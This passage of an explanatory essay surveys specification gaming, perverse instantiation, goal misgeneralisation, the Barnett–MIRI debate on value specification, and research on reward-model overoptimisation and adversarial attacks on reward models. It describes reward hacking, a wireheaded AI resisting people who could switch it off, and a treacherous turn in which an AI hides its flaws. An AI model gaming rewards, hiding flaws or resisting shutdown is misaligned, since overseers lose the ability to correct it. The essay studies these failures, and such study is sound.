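*Specification gaming* is the broadest term for failures like these, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of its objective but not the intent behind it. Wolf-Brenner gives the example of an AI that improves schoolchildren's grades by handing them the answers to the next test. Perverse instantiation is specification gaming by an AI that has the objective as its final goal. In the dramatic cases, the AI also has the power to remake people's lives.

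*Reward hacking* is specification gaming in reinforcement learning, where a system finds behaviour that raises its reward without achieving what the designers wanted. For example, a chatbot might pad its answers because longer answers score higher. It may have learned to do this without having any goal, let alone a plan to deceive its makers. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* compares reward hacking to teaching to the test.

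*Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences* (2018) uses Dario Amodei and colleagues' 2016 distinction between reward hacking and *negative side effects*, the harms that follow when nobody has modelled the consequences of an action well enough. In the tiling case, counting tiny faces as smiles is reward hacking, and the loss of whatever the AI took apart to make them is a negative side effect.

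In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system learns the wrong goal even though its makers specified the right one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an imagined AI that writes software and trains on programmers' comparisons of its proposed changes. The programmers judge well, but the AI learns to pursue clicks on the "merge" button that accepts a change, rather than useful changes. For a long time the best way to get clicks is to write useful code, so nobody can see the difference. Yudkowsky's two columns of smiles are similar in that every label in training was correct. Bostrom's cases differ because the stated goal is itself faulty.

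### When a surprising solution is what people wanted

In his paper at the 2021 Bled eConference, Wolf-Brenner mainly objects that Bostrom's definition of perverse instantiation is too broad. People often use AI precisely because it finds solutions they haven't thought of and so can't have specifically intended. If an unintended method is enough to make an instantiation perverse, the definition includes many of AI's successes.

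His best example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. Its designers intended it to win, but they could hardly have intended that move. Wolf-Brenner also describes AI agents that learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The seekers exploited how the simulation handled movement to surf on crates and get over the hiders' shelters.

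Even a few actions can combine in surprising ways. Wolf-Brenner imagines a digital mouse that can act in three ways and chain up to ten actions, and he says this allows well over 500 combinations. If order matters and actions can repeat, there are 88,572.

The definition excludes Move 37 because it requires a method to *violate* the programmers' intentions, not just fall outside them. We can test for this by asking whether the people who set the goal would reject the method once they understood it. AlphaGo's designers had no reason to reject a legal move that helped their program win, but almost anyone would reject paralysing the human race. Crate surfing is harder to classify because it would please researchers who wanted inventive play and annoy those who wanted realistic physics.

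*From Croesus to Computers* (2024) instead defines perverse instantiation as fulfilling a command in an unforeseen and harmful way. The harm condition excludes AlphaGo's Move 37, but the requirement that nobody foresaw the method is a mistake. Bostrom has already described an AI paralyzing people's faces into smiles, and it would still be perverse instantiation if an AI did this.

Wolf-Brenner also argues that we shouldn't blame an AI for a vague goal. "Make us smile" doesn't specify what counts as a smile, whether to maximise the number, length or intensity of smiles, or who "us" is, and it might even permit smiling corpses. If you ask for a sandwich without saying you're vegetarian, you can't accuse the person who brings you ham of violating your intentions. The argument is fair, but the danger doesn't depend on who is to blame, and an AI's mistake may be harder to undo than a wrong sandwich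 order.

Perverse instantiation remains hard to prevent despite his objection. If developers forbid surprising solutions, they lose much of what makes AI useful. In Go, the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, so a surprising move does no harm. When the goal involves smiles, somebody has to tell good surprises from bad ones, which takes the same judgement that the programmers failed to put into the goal.

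### The argument in five premises

Bostrom doesn't set out the argument as a list, but the smile cases rest on five premises:

1. A signal stands in for what people want. It could be a smile detector's output, a learned score or a criterion written in code.
2. Some states that people would reject score higher on that signal than the states they want, or score as well and cost less to bring about.
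3. The trained system pursues the signal.
4. It acts widely in the world over a long horizon, so that distant consequences of its actions count towards its success.
5. Nobody corrects it in time.

The second premise concerns the outcome the signal ranks highest. A signal could match people's judgments in every ordinary situation and still give its top score to a monstrous outcome.

The third premise doesn't follow from the fact that the signal was used in training. The thermostat that learned to keep a room at 70°F, for example, did not pursue its reward. The premise also leaves open how hard the system pursues the signal. Someone might try to limit this pursuit by asking for a fixed number of smiles instead of as many as possible. Bostrom replies, using paperclips as his example, that a sensible AI would never be completely certain it had reached its target, so it would keep making more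 to be safe. This argument works only if the AI thinks a tiny gain in certainty is worth the effort. Many human goals aren't like that. Most people, for instance, stop after checking once or twice that the door is locked.

Bostrom made the fourth premise explicit when he retold the smile case for a magazine. According to Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), he imagined the AI "taking control of the world around us" and then paralysing our faces. *Extinction Risks from AI* explains that vast numbers of tiny smiling pictures would not be a catastrophe in themselves, but the best way to make them might involve dismantling large parts of the Earth. Grace's guide notes that short time horizons, and goals that take few resources to fulfil, should make an AI less inclined to stockpile them for the long term.

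The treacherous turn is Bostrom's main reason for the fifth premise, since people can't correct a flaw that hasn't appeared or that the AI is hiding. He adds that people would become less watchful after years of seeing smarter systems cause fewer accidents, because they would reasonably conclude that smarter systems are safer.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. They aren't independent, because a more capable system could find more of the states that people reject, act more widely and be harder to stop. If the premises were independent, giving each an 80% chance would mean about a 33% chance that all five are true.

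Tiling, face paralysis and wireheading need these premises in different forms:

| Premise | Tiling | Face paralysis | Wireheading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal stands in for what people want | The detector's output stands in for smiles | Smiles stand in for well-being | A reward signal stands in for success, however well it measures it |
| Rejected states score higher or cost less | Things that aren't smiles count as smiles | Forced smiles are cheaper or more reliable than happy ones | A seized signal can beat any honest score |
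| The system pursues the signal | It pursues whatever the detector counts | It pursues smiles themselves | It pursues the reward itself |
| It acts widely over a long horizon | Needed to turn matter into faces | Needed to reach everybody's face | Needed only for wider harm, since access to the reward mechanism is enough for the seizure |
| Nobody corrects it in time | Needed | Needed | Needed only for lasting harm |

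A wireheaded machine with no influence on the outside world would be useless, and its engineers would restart it. It becomes dangerous if it also wants the reward to continue. *Extinction Risks from AI* suggests that it might then work to survive for a long time or run many fast copies of itself, and people who can switch it off would be in its way.

Better human feedback could therefore prevent some of these failures but not others. A reward model that matched people's judgments of every possible state of the world, including how it came about, would remove the second premise for both tiling and face paralysis. It would not prevent wireheading, because a system that seizes its reward bypasses the reward model. It also would not rule out the AI that pursues clicks on the merge button, since that AI learned the wrong goal from correct feedback.

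## Whether learning from people gives a machine the intended concept

In 2008 Yudkowsky had no trained system that could show which of his two concepts of a smile a machine would learn. Language models trained on an enormous amount of human writing now use words like "smile" and "happy" much as people do. Some people think this refutes the tiling case. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, answer that they never doubted a very intelligent machine could learn what people want.

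The two sides are often talking about different achievements. A machine *understands* human values if it can predict what people would welcome or object to. *Value specification* means supplying a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones well enough for a machine to optimise it. A machine is *motivated* by human values if it acts to bring about what people value. A con artist understands what his victims want but won't share that knowledge honestly or act on their behalf. A wine judge can give reliable scores without wanting to drink any of the wine.

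### Values with a piece missing

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until the outcome you specify happens. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so you show it her photograph and ask for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If you add a rule against explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck.

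You wanted her alive, unburned, not traumatised, and still in touch with her family. You would accept the death of the family dog if saving her required it, but you'd rather avoid it. Each of these preferences could matter in some rescue, and you can't tell beforehand which ones will. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

Yudkowsky later made a stronger claim, known as the *fragility of value*, about a machine that captures nearly all of human morality but misses a piece. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), quotes Yudkowsky's view that losing a single dimension of value can be enough to make the future worthless. For example, a machine with no notion of boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. Yudkowsky also thought that the value of what an AI made from an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile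 happiness would fall rapidly as the definition was altered.

Katja Grace, who wrote the reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, answers with the example of faces. Like human values, a face is fragile, since it looks terrible without a nose even if everything else is perfect. Nobody can write down a full set of rules for what makes a face look right, but image generators that learn from photographs include noses. If a machine can learn all the parts of a face from examples, it may be able to learn all the parts of human values too.

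Carlsmith credits Grace with the related point that Yudkowsky's examples are "slightly different" in a rather particular way, because each removes a whole component, such as boredom, consciousness or contact with reality. A programmer working from a list could easily leave one out, but a network that learns from examples is more likely to get many things slightly wrong. We need a separate argument that this would be just as bad.

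The faces argument is a good answer to the claim that a machine must lose a vital part of any complicated concept it learns. It's weaker as an argument about optimisation, because an image generator produces typical faces, whereas a machine that maximises a score searches for the most extreme ones, which have the fewest examples in the training data.

Carlsmith also doubts that fragility can be as severe as Yudkowsky sometimes suggests, because the same argument would apply to people. Some of his friends would be content with one perfect experience repeated forever, or with a pleasant simulation, and Yudkowsky counts both of these futures as worthless. If any small difference in values ruins the outcome once somebody optimises hard enough, then most of us would be disastrous rulers of the universe by one another's standards. Carlsmith thinks many people would do much better. But he admits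 that we can't assume people's values would converge if they thought for longer, and he says that anyone arguing for fragility has to explain when and why a nearly right goal diverges from the right one.

### Barnett's case that specification got easier

Image generators are evidence about learning a concept, but someone still has to extract the concept in a usable form. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) claims that GPT-4 had made substantial progress towards this for human values, and that MIRI's researchers should therefore consider alignment somewhat easier than they used to.

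Barnett begins with earlier statements about the problem. Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained alignment, defined the value identification problem as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent and distinguishing them from non-valuable outcomes". It named the complexity of human values as a central difficulty. Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, calling it a fairly realistic depiction of AI. He said the critical work was both to learn the right objective and to connect it properly to the part of the machine that maximises it. Barnett takes this as evidence that MIRI thought both would be hard.

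He makes the same case from an essay whose title people often quote against him, Rob Bensinger's *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013). Bensinger, also of MIRI, was answering critics who thought that a machine so confused about human pleasure would never have become powerful. He replied that programmers have to write the machine's *utility function*, the rule by which it ranks outcomes, before they fully understand human values themselves. The machine keeps using that function even after it understands our values. The programmers can't solve this by telling it to adopt better values once it is wise enough, because they would have to write that instruction in code too, and the early machine would have no way to interpret it as they meant it.

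Barnett points out that this genie cares a great deal about its instructions, but not about what its makers meant by them. If so, a better function would have prevented the disaster, and it is unfair to cite the essay as proof that MIRI worried only about machines that ignore the function they are given.

Barnett distinguishes having such a function from having a machine that understands people. A machine that merely understands our values might lie about them or say nothing, whereas a solution to value specification has to give us answers that we can see and use. He thinks GPT-4 did this, because it generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and followed requests as they were meant, not in some absurdly literal way. He expected that people could soon ask a successor that handled images as well as text whether an outcome was good, and use its answers as an adequate "human value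 function".

By "adequate" Barnett means about as good as an ordinary person. To defend this standard, he quotes the passage in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* where Yudkowsky describes the task as capturing all the judgements "you would make". You presumably have those judgements already, even if you aren't a moral genius. He also quotes a later essay in which Yudkowsky says that he isn't demanding perfect values, and that current methods can't even get a machine not to kill everybody.

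Barnett's conclusion is narrower than many of his readers thought. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that the problem is completely solved. In the comments, he said that getting a machine to care about the right thing seemed to be the hard part, and that a full solution would probably require a much better understanding of what happens inside neural networks.

He suspects that MIRI's writers expected computers to understand ordinary language only just before becoming superintelligent, too late for anyone to use that understanding. Bensinger has said that he and Yudkowsky did not predict language ability like GPT-3's or GPT-4's so early. Because this ability came early, developers can now try to build a goal from a model that already has a decent concept of happiness, which Bostrom's argument assumed they couldn't do.

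The argument does not depend on GPT-4, which several generations of models have since replaced. A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording but kept his view. He said that people around 2015 had expected a general AI to pursue a subtly flawed goal to its logical extreme, but that the language models people use mostly carry out instructions as the user intended.

### Knowing what people want and wanting it

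Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would give a thumbs-up. He thought it would be hard to get anything in particular into its preferences, and that the complexity of human values makes this harder because there is more to get in. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. Good bearings might be useful if you could build the machine, but progress on them shouldn't make you much more hopeful about building it.

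In a note he added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024, Yudkowsky said the same about the Outcome Pump. He wrote that the story is about how much information a human morality contains, not what an AI can or can't understand.

Barnett replied that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was attacking. Another commenter tried to summarize the remaining disagreement. In that summary, MIRI argues that human values are a small and complicated target, so nobody should expect a machine to end up with them by luck. Barnett's point is that a short piece of code can now refer to the whole target by telling the machine to call GPT and ask it what is good. Barnett accepted this summary as reasonably accurate.

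A critic objected that a short program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, which nobody thinks would solve alignment. Others replied that a person on the phone would be slower than the machine and lack most of the context, while a language model could be part of the machine and have access to all its information. I find this reply convincing as an argument that the model would give better advice, but the machine would still need a reason to follow it.

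MIRI's papers distinguished knowing what was intended from being motivated by it before GPT-4 existed. Barnett quotes the institute's 2017 research agenda, which compares the problem to human evolution. We know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but learning this hasn't made people give up contraception. In the same passage, MIRI calls it implausible, perhaps impossible, to write out people's full intentions in a form a machine can read. So the record supports both Barnett's claim that MIRI expected specification to be difficult and MIRI's claim that it expected a further difficulty after that.

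Bensinger gave a reason why motivation might be harder to teach than understanding. When a machine has false beliefs, "reality 'bites back'" because its predictions fail, and a fault in its reasoning about biology will probably cause trouble in economics too. But a machine with bad preferences can still make excellent predictions in both fields. Another commenter objected that developers can make training penalize whatever they like. If half the training examples reward decent behaviour, training penalizes indecent behaviour as much as a mistake in arithmetic.

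Bensinger answered with the example of a machine that its developers train to maximise the number of diamonds in the universe. Suppose it wants to calculate digits of pi, and believes that making diamonds is the best way to get to do this. It will behave just like a machine that wants diamonds, so training has nothing to correct. The objector was right that training can punish any bad behaviour that shows up. But Bensinger's example assumes a machine that already has long-range goals and reasons about how its makers will react, and nobody in the thread showed that ordinary training produces one.

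A further comment explains why better understanding might not help even though it makes human values easier to refer to. It can make the wrong goals easier to refer to as well. Suppose that, given everything a machine knows, it takes 30 bits of information to pick out "what is good for people" and 20 bits to pick out "what people will approve of". (The numbers are invented.) If training favours simpler goals and halves a goal's odds for every extra bit, approval is the likelier result by

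$$2^{30-20} = 1024 \text{ to } 1.$$

If the machine had a better model of the world, the two goals might take 20 bits and 10 bits. Both would be easier to pick out, but the odds would still be 1,024 to 1. To change the odds, developers would need evidence that separates the two goals, or a training method that favours the right one. Nobody knows the real numbers, and they might favour the goal we want.

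Some commenters doubted that predicting and wanting are so separate in a language model. A model's output is useful because developers can turn its prediction of what a helpful assistant would write into help. One asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't hold them, when we know so little about how it works inside. Vojta Kovarik, who largely sides with MIRI, was willing to say that current models do care about our preferences. He wanted powerful systems to care *robustly*, without competing concerns, in new situations, and under much more pressure to optimise. He would become more optimistic if developers could make a model that users can't trick into ignoring its guardrails, without relying on separate filters.

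### A concept that is safe to optimise

Soares had a different objection, which applies even if a machine will faithfully maximise whatever function we give it. GPT-4 could tell you to call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. But Soares thinks the difficult part of value specification is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", and that answering many everyday dilemmas correctly doesn't do this.

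Barnett thought this understated GPT-4's abilities, since it could discuss much subtler moral questions. He said that if ordinary humans can single out such concepts, GPT-4 nearly could too. Soares replied that ordinary humans can't, at least not directly or in a form that could be connected to a superintelligent optimiser. He thought sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by describing a process for working out what is worth wanting. When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares said that if the next few models were trained only on text from before 1991 and asked what superintelligent machines should do, he didn't expect them to invent a good indirect proposal. He admitted that this would test the relevant ability only loosely.

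Bensinger defended the cauldron story in a similar way. He argued that a broom could understand the word "fill" and still flood the room, because it is hard to rank every possible state of the world so that a machine aiming for the top of the ranking fills the cauldron without doing serious damage. Another commenter replied that developers train AI systems to do small, harmless tasks all the time. Bensinger's side could answer that this works while people can check the machine's plans, but may stop working when they can't.

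A function can pass Barnett's test and fail Soares's. A person who judges 999 outcomes in a thousand correctly is a very good judge, but a powerful optimiser may find the one that person misjudges and choose it every time. Barnett has shown that we can get the good judge easily. If Soares is right about what specification requires, this is useful progress on a smaller problem than the one MIRI was writing about.

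How much of Soares's standard we need depends on what we are building. Replying to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that safe AI doesn't require long-term goals that we would be happy to see a machine optimise extremely hard. He thinks this matters most for systems of intermediate capability, which people could use to help make later ones safe. An assistant that does a limited job and respects ordinary limits may need only ordinary judgement. Soares's standard applies to a machine that will decide what happens to the galaxy, like the one in the tiling case.

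### Values now and values on reflection

Part of the argument between Barnett and MIRI is about what "human values" means. It can mean what people say when you ask them what is good, or what they would endorse if they knew more and had thought about it for much longer. Barnett mostly uses the first sense, while Yudkowsky has often used the second. In Yudkowsky's proposal for an ideal machine, *coherent extrapolated volition*, the machine works out what humanity would want after that kind of reflection.

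A model trained on human writing has plenty of evidence about what people value now, but much less about what they would value after full reflection, because nobody has finished reflecting. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* asks whether saving your mother would be worth losing every copy of a Bach fugue, and how much a chimpanzee is worth. A language model can reproduce the range of answers people give to these questions, but if people would change their minds after a century of argument, their new answers aren't in the training data.

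One commenter imagined people with all their mental abilities enhanced, who might turn their inconsistent desires into coherent preferences. A language model enhanced in the same way might only get better at predicting what such people would say, and you would first have to tell it which of the many possible enhancements you meant.

Barnett treats Yudkowsky's ideal as something to aim for if everything else has gone well, rather than the minimum needed to survive. I think he is right about survival, because people don't need a century of reflection to know that they don't want an AI to dismantle them. But "human-level moral judgement" is a much better standard for an AI that has to avoid obvious catastrophes than for one that will design the future. A fair amount of the thread consists of people defending the standard for one of these tasks against objections to the standard for the other.

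### Would a present-day model count a molecular smiley as a happy person?

A current language model would almost certainly answer no if asked whether a microscopic smiley face is a happy person, and nobody had to label pictures of molecular smileys to teach it that. People write about happiness in connection with minds, bodies, friends and work, and hardly anyone writes as though a drawing could be happy. Hibbard thought in 2006 that a machine could learn to agree with people about the cases on which they agree with one another, and he seems to have been right about this one.

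It isn't a very demanding test, though. Yudkowsky's example has been online since 2008, in *Magical Categories* and in many retellings, always with the explanation that nobody wanted the smileys. A model trained on internet text has probably read the question together with the answer. When Yudkowsky chose the example, it stood for everything a machine's makers wouldn't think to label, but it no longer can, because people have now thought about it at length.

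The wording of the question also supplies most of the answer, because describing an object as a "molecular smiley face" tells the model that it isn't a person. A machine acting in the world would have to work out that description itself from camera images or other measurements. One of the Arbital passages that Barnett quotes describes the ideal as a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its value. A chatbot judging outcomes that somebody has already described in words only has to assign the value. If you showed an image model a close-up of the smiley and asked whether the face was smiling, "yes" would be a good answer, as it is for the Mona Lisa.

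Reward models might inherit the right concept from language models. Stephen McAleese noted in the comments on Barnett's post that a reward model starts out as a language model, so it should contain everything that language model knows. But the contractors whose choices trained it never had to choose between a happy person and a galaxy filled with smiley faces. The reward model probably has the relevant knowledge, but we can't assume that this knowledge determines its scores.

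The answer "no" still shows that a machine can learn Yudkowsky's concept A, a smiling human, from ordinary human data, and that a learner doesn't have to end up with B. If developers used such a model's considered judgement as the signal, they would remove the mistake behind the tiling case, unless the optimiser found some other object that the model mistook for a happy person. They would also have to make sure the machine acted on this judgement rather than on a cruder recogniser like the one in Hibbard's 2001 design.

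## What scores highest on a learned reward model

Current language models can distinguish a molecular smiley face from a happy person. But a powerful optimiser may still find rare errors that ordinary testing may miss.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million possible replies is gibberish that a reward model scores above every good reply. If developers test the model on 10,000 random replies, they have a 99% chance of missing the problem. A chatbot that picks the highest-scoring of 16 replies will almost never encounter the gibberish either. But a search through ten million replies will almost certainly find some of it and choose it, even though the reward model is just as accurate as in the other two cases.

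Small random errors also collect at the top. If every score is a reply's true quality plus some luck, the highest scorers will tend to be both better and luckier than average, like the winners of a quiz that involves guessing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of the effect. If quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero, then

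$$\text{expected quality} = \text{score} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the errors have half the standard deviation of quality, the fraction is 0.8, and a reply that scores 3 points above average is on average 2.4 points better.

Errors that don't depend on the reply are disappointing but fairly safe, because a higher score still means a better reply on average. Replies can get worse as their scores rise only if the errors depend on the reply. The errors might, for example, be largest for strange text that no contractor compared.

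### Adversarial examples

Researchers first studied such errors closely in image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an input that looks normal to people but that someone has altered to make a network give the wrong answer. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay by Zack Davis, explains how to make one. Training involves calculating how the network's error would change if each of its internal settings changed slightly, then moving the settings in the direction that reduces the error. An attacker can do the same calculation for the pixels of an image, then make some a little darker and others a little lighter to increase the error. People don't notice the difference, but the network may now be completely confident in a nonsensical answer.

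Davis describes two explanations, and both may be partly right. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks rely on fine patterns that people don't see but that do help predict the label. They trained a classifier only on adversarial images, such as birds altered so that a network would classify them as bicycles, and it did well on ordinary photographs. The clouds in Yudkowsky's tank story similarly predicted every label the researchers had.

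The other explanation is that a network can learn a boundary that is slightly wrong in places that random tests almost never reach. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two spheres, one inside the other, in a high-dimensional space. After a million training examples, it made no errors on 10 million new points. But along most directions its boundary lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one, so some points on each sphere were on the wrong side, and a search could find them even though random sampling had not.

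### What the highest-scoring text looks like

For one-word replies, we can check every candidate. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten publicly available reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens and others about 256,000, including fragments of words and computer code.

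One reward model with two billion parameters gave its highest score to "LOVE" and its second highest to "felicity". Other spellings of "love" came next, followed by words such as "wonder", "hope", "joy" and "bliss". Many people would give one of these answers, and nothing stranger in the model's vocabulary scored higher.

The models' rankings also differed a good deal, even when developers had trained them for similar purposes, and their scores for common tokens were too high. They gave lower scores to references to some groups of people, including Black people and Jews. Christian and colleagues suggest this may be a side effect of training against harmful text. Looking only at the top of the rankings would miss this last fault.

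Researchers can't search every possible longer reply, so they have to look for high-scoring bad text deliberately. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues trained a language model to attack reward models. The attacker received the highest reward when the target reward model scored its reply above an ordinary one and a second reward model scored the same reply very low. The second model helped steer the search towards replies that were actually bad.

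The attacker found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to replies that only repeated the prompt, another to long replies with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Four people compared the attacker's replies with ordinary ones, without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the ordinary reply in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases for the three models, even though the reward models had scored the attacker's replies higher.

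Some terrible replies get excellent scores, but ordinary training doesn't usually lead to them, and often finds decent replies first. Bukharin and colleagues trained policies for three times as many steps as gave the best results, without rewarding them for finding bad text. When the same people compared these policies' replies, they disagreed with the reward model only 18% to 24% of the time. In a related test with an artificial judge, many of the overtrained replies were still good but had minor quirks such as excessive formatting.

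### How the real score rises and falls

To measure overoptimisation, you need to know the gold reward, the score that the proxy stands in for. Asking people to judge every reply would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters as the gold standard. They trained smaller reward models, with three million to three billion parameters, on its choices and used these as proxies. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) had used a similar method for video games, generating artificial human preferences from each game's true score. That score could also be used to check how well the resulting player really did.

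Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxies in two ways. In *best-of-n selection*, the policy writes *n* replies and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the training process changes the policy itself. They measured how far each method moved from the starting policy by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that these formulas fitted the change in gold reward:

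$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets how much gold reward the optimiser gains at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the proxy and the method. All logarithms are natural.

For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so we can work out *d* for any number of samples. The following table uses invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2.

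| Replies sampled | Distance *d* | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5 | 0 |

The first 16 replies provide most of the benefit, which peaks at about 1,400. By 200 billion, the chosen reply is no better than the first one the policy would have written. The last row is an extrapolation, because the experiment stopped at 60,000 replies. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results from there to 60,000.

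The decline is slower in the formula for reinforcement learning, where the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak instead of twice. But we can't compare the two methods by distance alone, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy to achieve the same improvement.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy did not overoptimise more, which is surprising if you expect a more capable system to find more of the proxy's mistakes. However, the experiment compared only two policy sizes, and neither policy could manipulate the proxy on purpose. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for a system that can.

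They attribute most of the decline to replies moving outside the training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a proxy may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. Their gold standard was itself a reward model, so the experiment leaves out errors that human judges would make.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train the policy on the comparisons themselves. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward and found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for length didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

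### How much optimisation the data can support

More comparisons may make a reward model safer to optimise. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a simple model of choosing among replies to estimate how many are needed. It assumes that the quality of each reply is an independent draw from a bell curve. The best of *n* draws is then typically about √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above average, which grows very slowly with *n*.

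A set of *M* comparisons can mention at most 2*M* different replies. In this model, the comparisons contain no information about any other reply, so even a perfect optimiser can't do better than choose the best of those 2*M*. A limit of *K* on the KL divergence restricts the choice in much the same way. Together they give

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and *p* is the share of replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Roughly, the gain grows as the square root of the smaller of *K* and log *M*. Once *K* is larger than log *M*, moving further from the starting policy can't help, and it gives the optimiser more room to exploit the proxy's errors.

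Extra optimisation therefore requires much more data. Ignoring the constants, 1,000 comparisons support an optimisation budget of about 6.9. Doubling that budget requires squaring the number of comparisons to a million, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Doubling it again would require a trillion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 600 replies and paired them into 300 comparisons for the gold model to label. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each proxy then chose from up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold reward its choices reached for any number of replies.

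For the smallest proxy, the square root of log *M* accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for the square root of *M* and 57.1% for *M* itself, so the benefit of more data clearly diminishes. But log *M* without the square root accounted for 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better when the researchers made the labels noisy. The advantage of using the square root of log *M* was clearer for the larger proxies. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the gain grows very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. It used no human labels or reinforcement learning.

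Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, dispute the square-root law for KL divergence. They prove that the best possible gain equals the weight of the KL penalty times the sum of the divergences in both directions, from the old policy to the new one and back. The two results are compatible in the case Aouad and colleagues study. If rewards follow a bell curve, the two divergences are equal, and the exact formula reduces to σ√(2*K*). For other distributions, the exact formula can give a different answer.

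In tests on safety and summarisation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n selection came close to this limit, while two common reinforcement learning algorithms fell well short of it. Some of the distance between today's policies and their starting points therefore adds no reward, even as measured by the proxy.

The data requirement gives some support to the view that RLHF only postpones the thought experiments. If optimisers keep getting stronger, the people who supply the comparisons will fall behind. But the theorem assumes that learning about one reply tells you nothing about any other, whereas a reward model built on a language model already encodes a lot of information about text. The theorem also bounds how much an optimiser can gain, and doesn't imply that a policy which exceeds its budget will do something terrible.

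### Errors that a KL penalty doesn't catch

The standard defence is the KL penalty, which lowers a policy's reward as it moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that in their experiments the penalty worked much like stopping training early. The policy ended up closer to the start, but its gold reward was no higher than that of an unpenalised policy at the same distance. They caution that other training settings might give a different result.

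Stopping early is useful if a policy has to change a lot before it can exploit the reward model badly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether it does depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution has *heavy tails* if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an enormous average score while staying almost identical to the starting policy, by very occasionally producing a reply with an extremely high score.

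Suppose the chance that an ordinary reply scores above *t* is 1/*t*³. If a policy raises the chance of scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred, its average score rises by at least about 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the chance of scoring above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least about 10 points, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. With a high enough threshold, the policy can get the same gain with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the chance of scoring above *t* were *e*⁻ᵗ, which isn't heavy-tailed, getting that gain this way would take a KL divergence of about 10, however high the threshold.

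The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined did not seem to have this problem. The scores that two openly available models gave to tens of thousands of texts were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for high-scoring strings of tokens, but the best they found scored only a few points above normal replies. These strings were so improbable that using them 1% of the time would increase KL divergence by more than 13 while raising the average score by less than 0.03. A better search might find worse cases, since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

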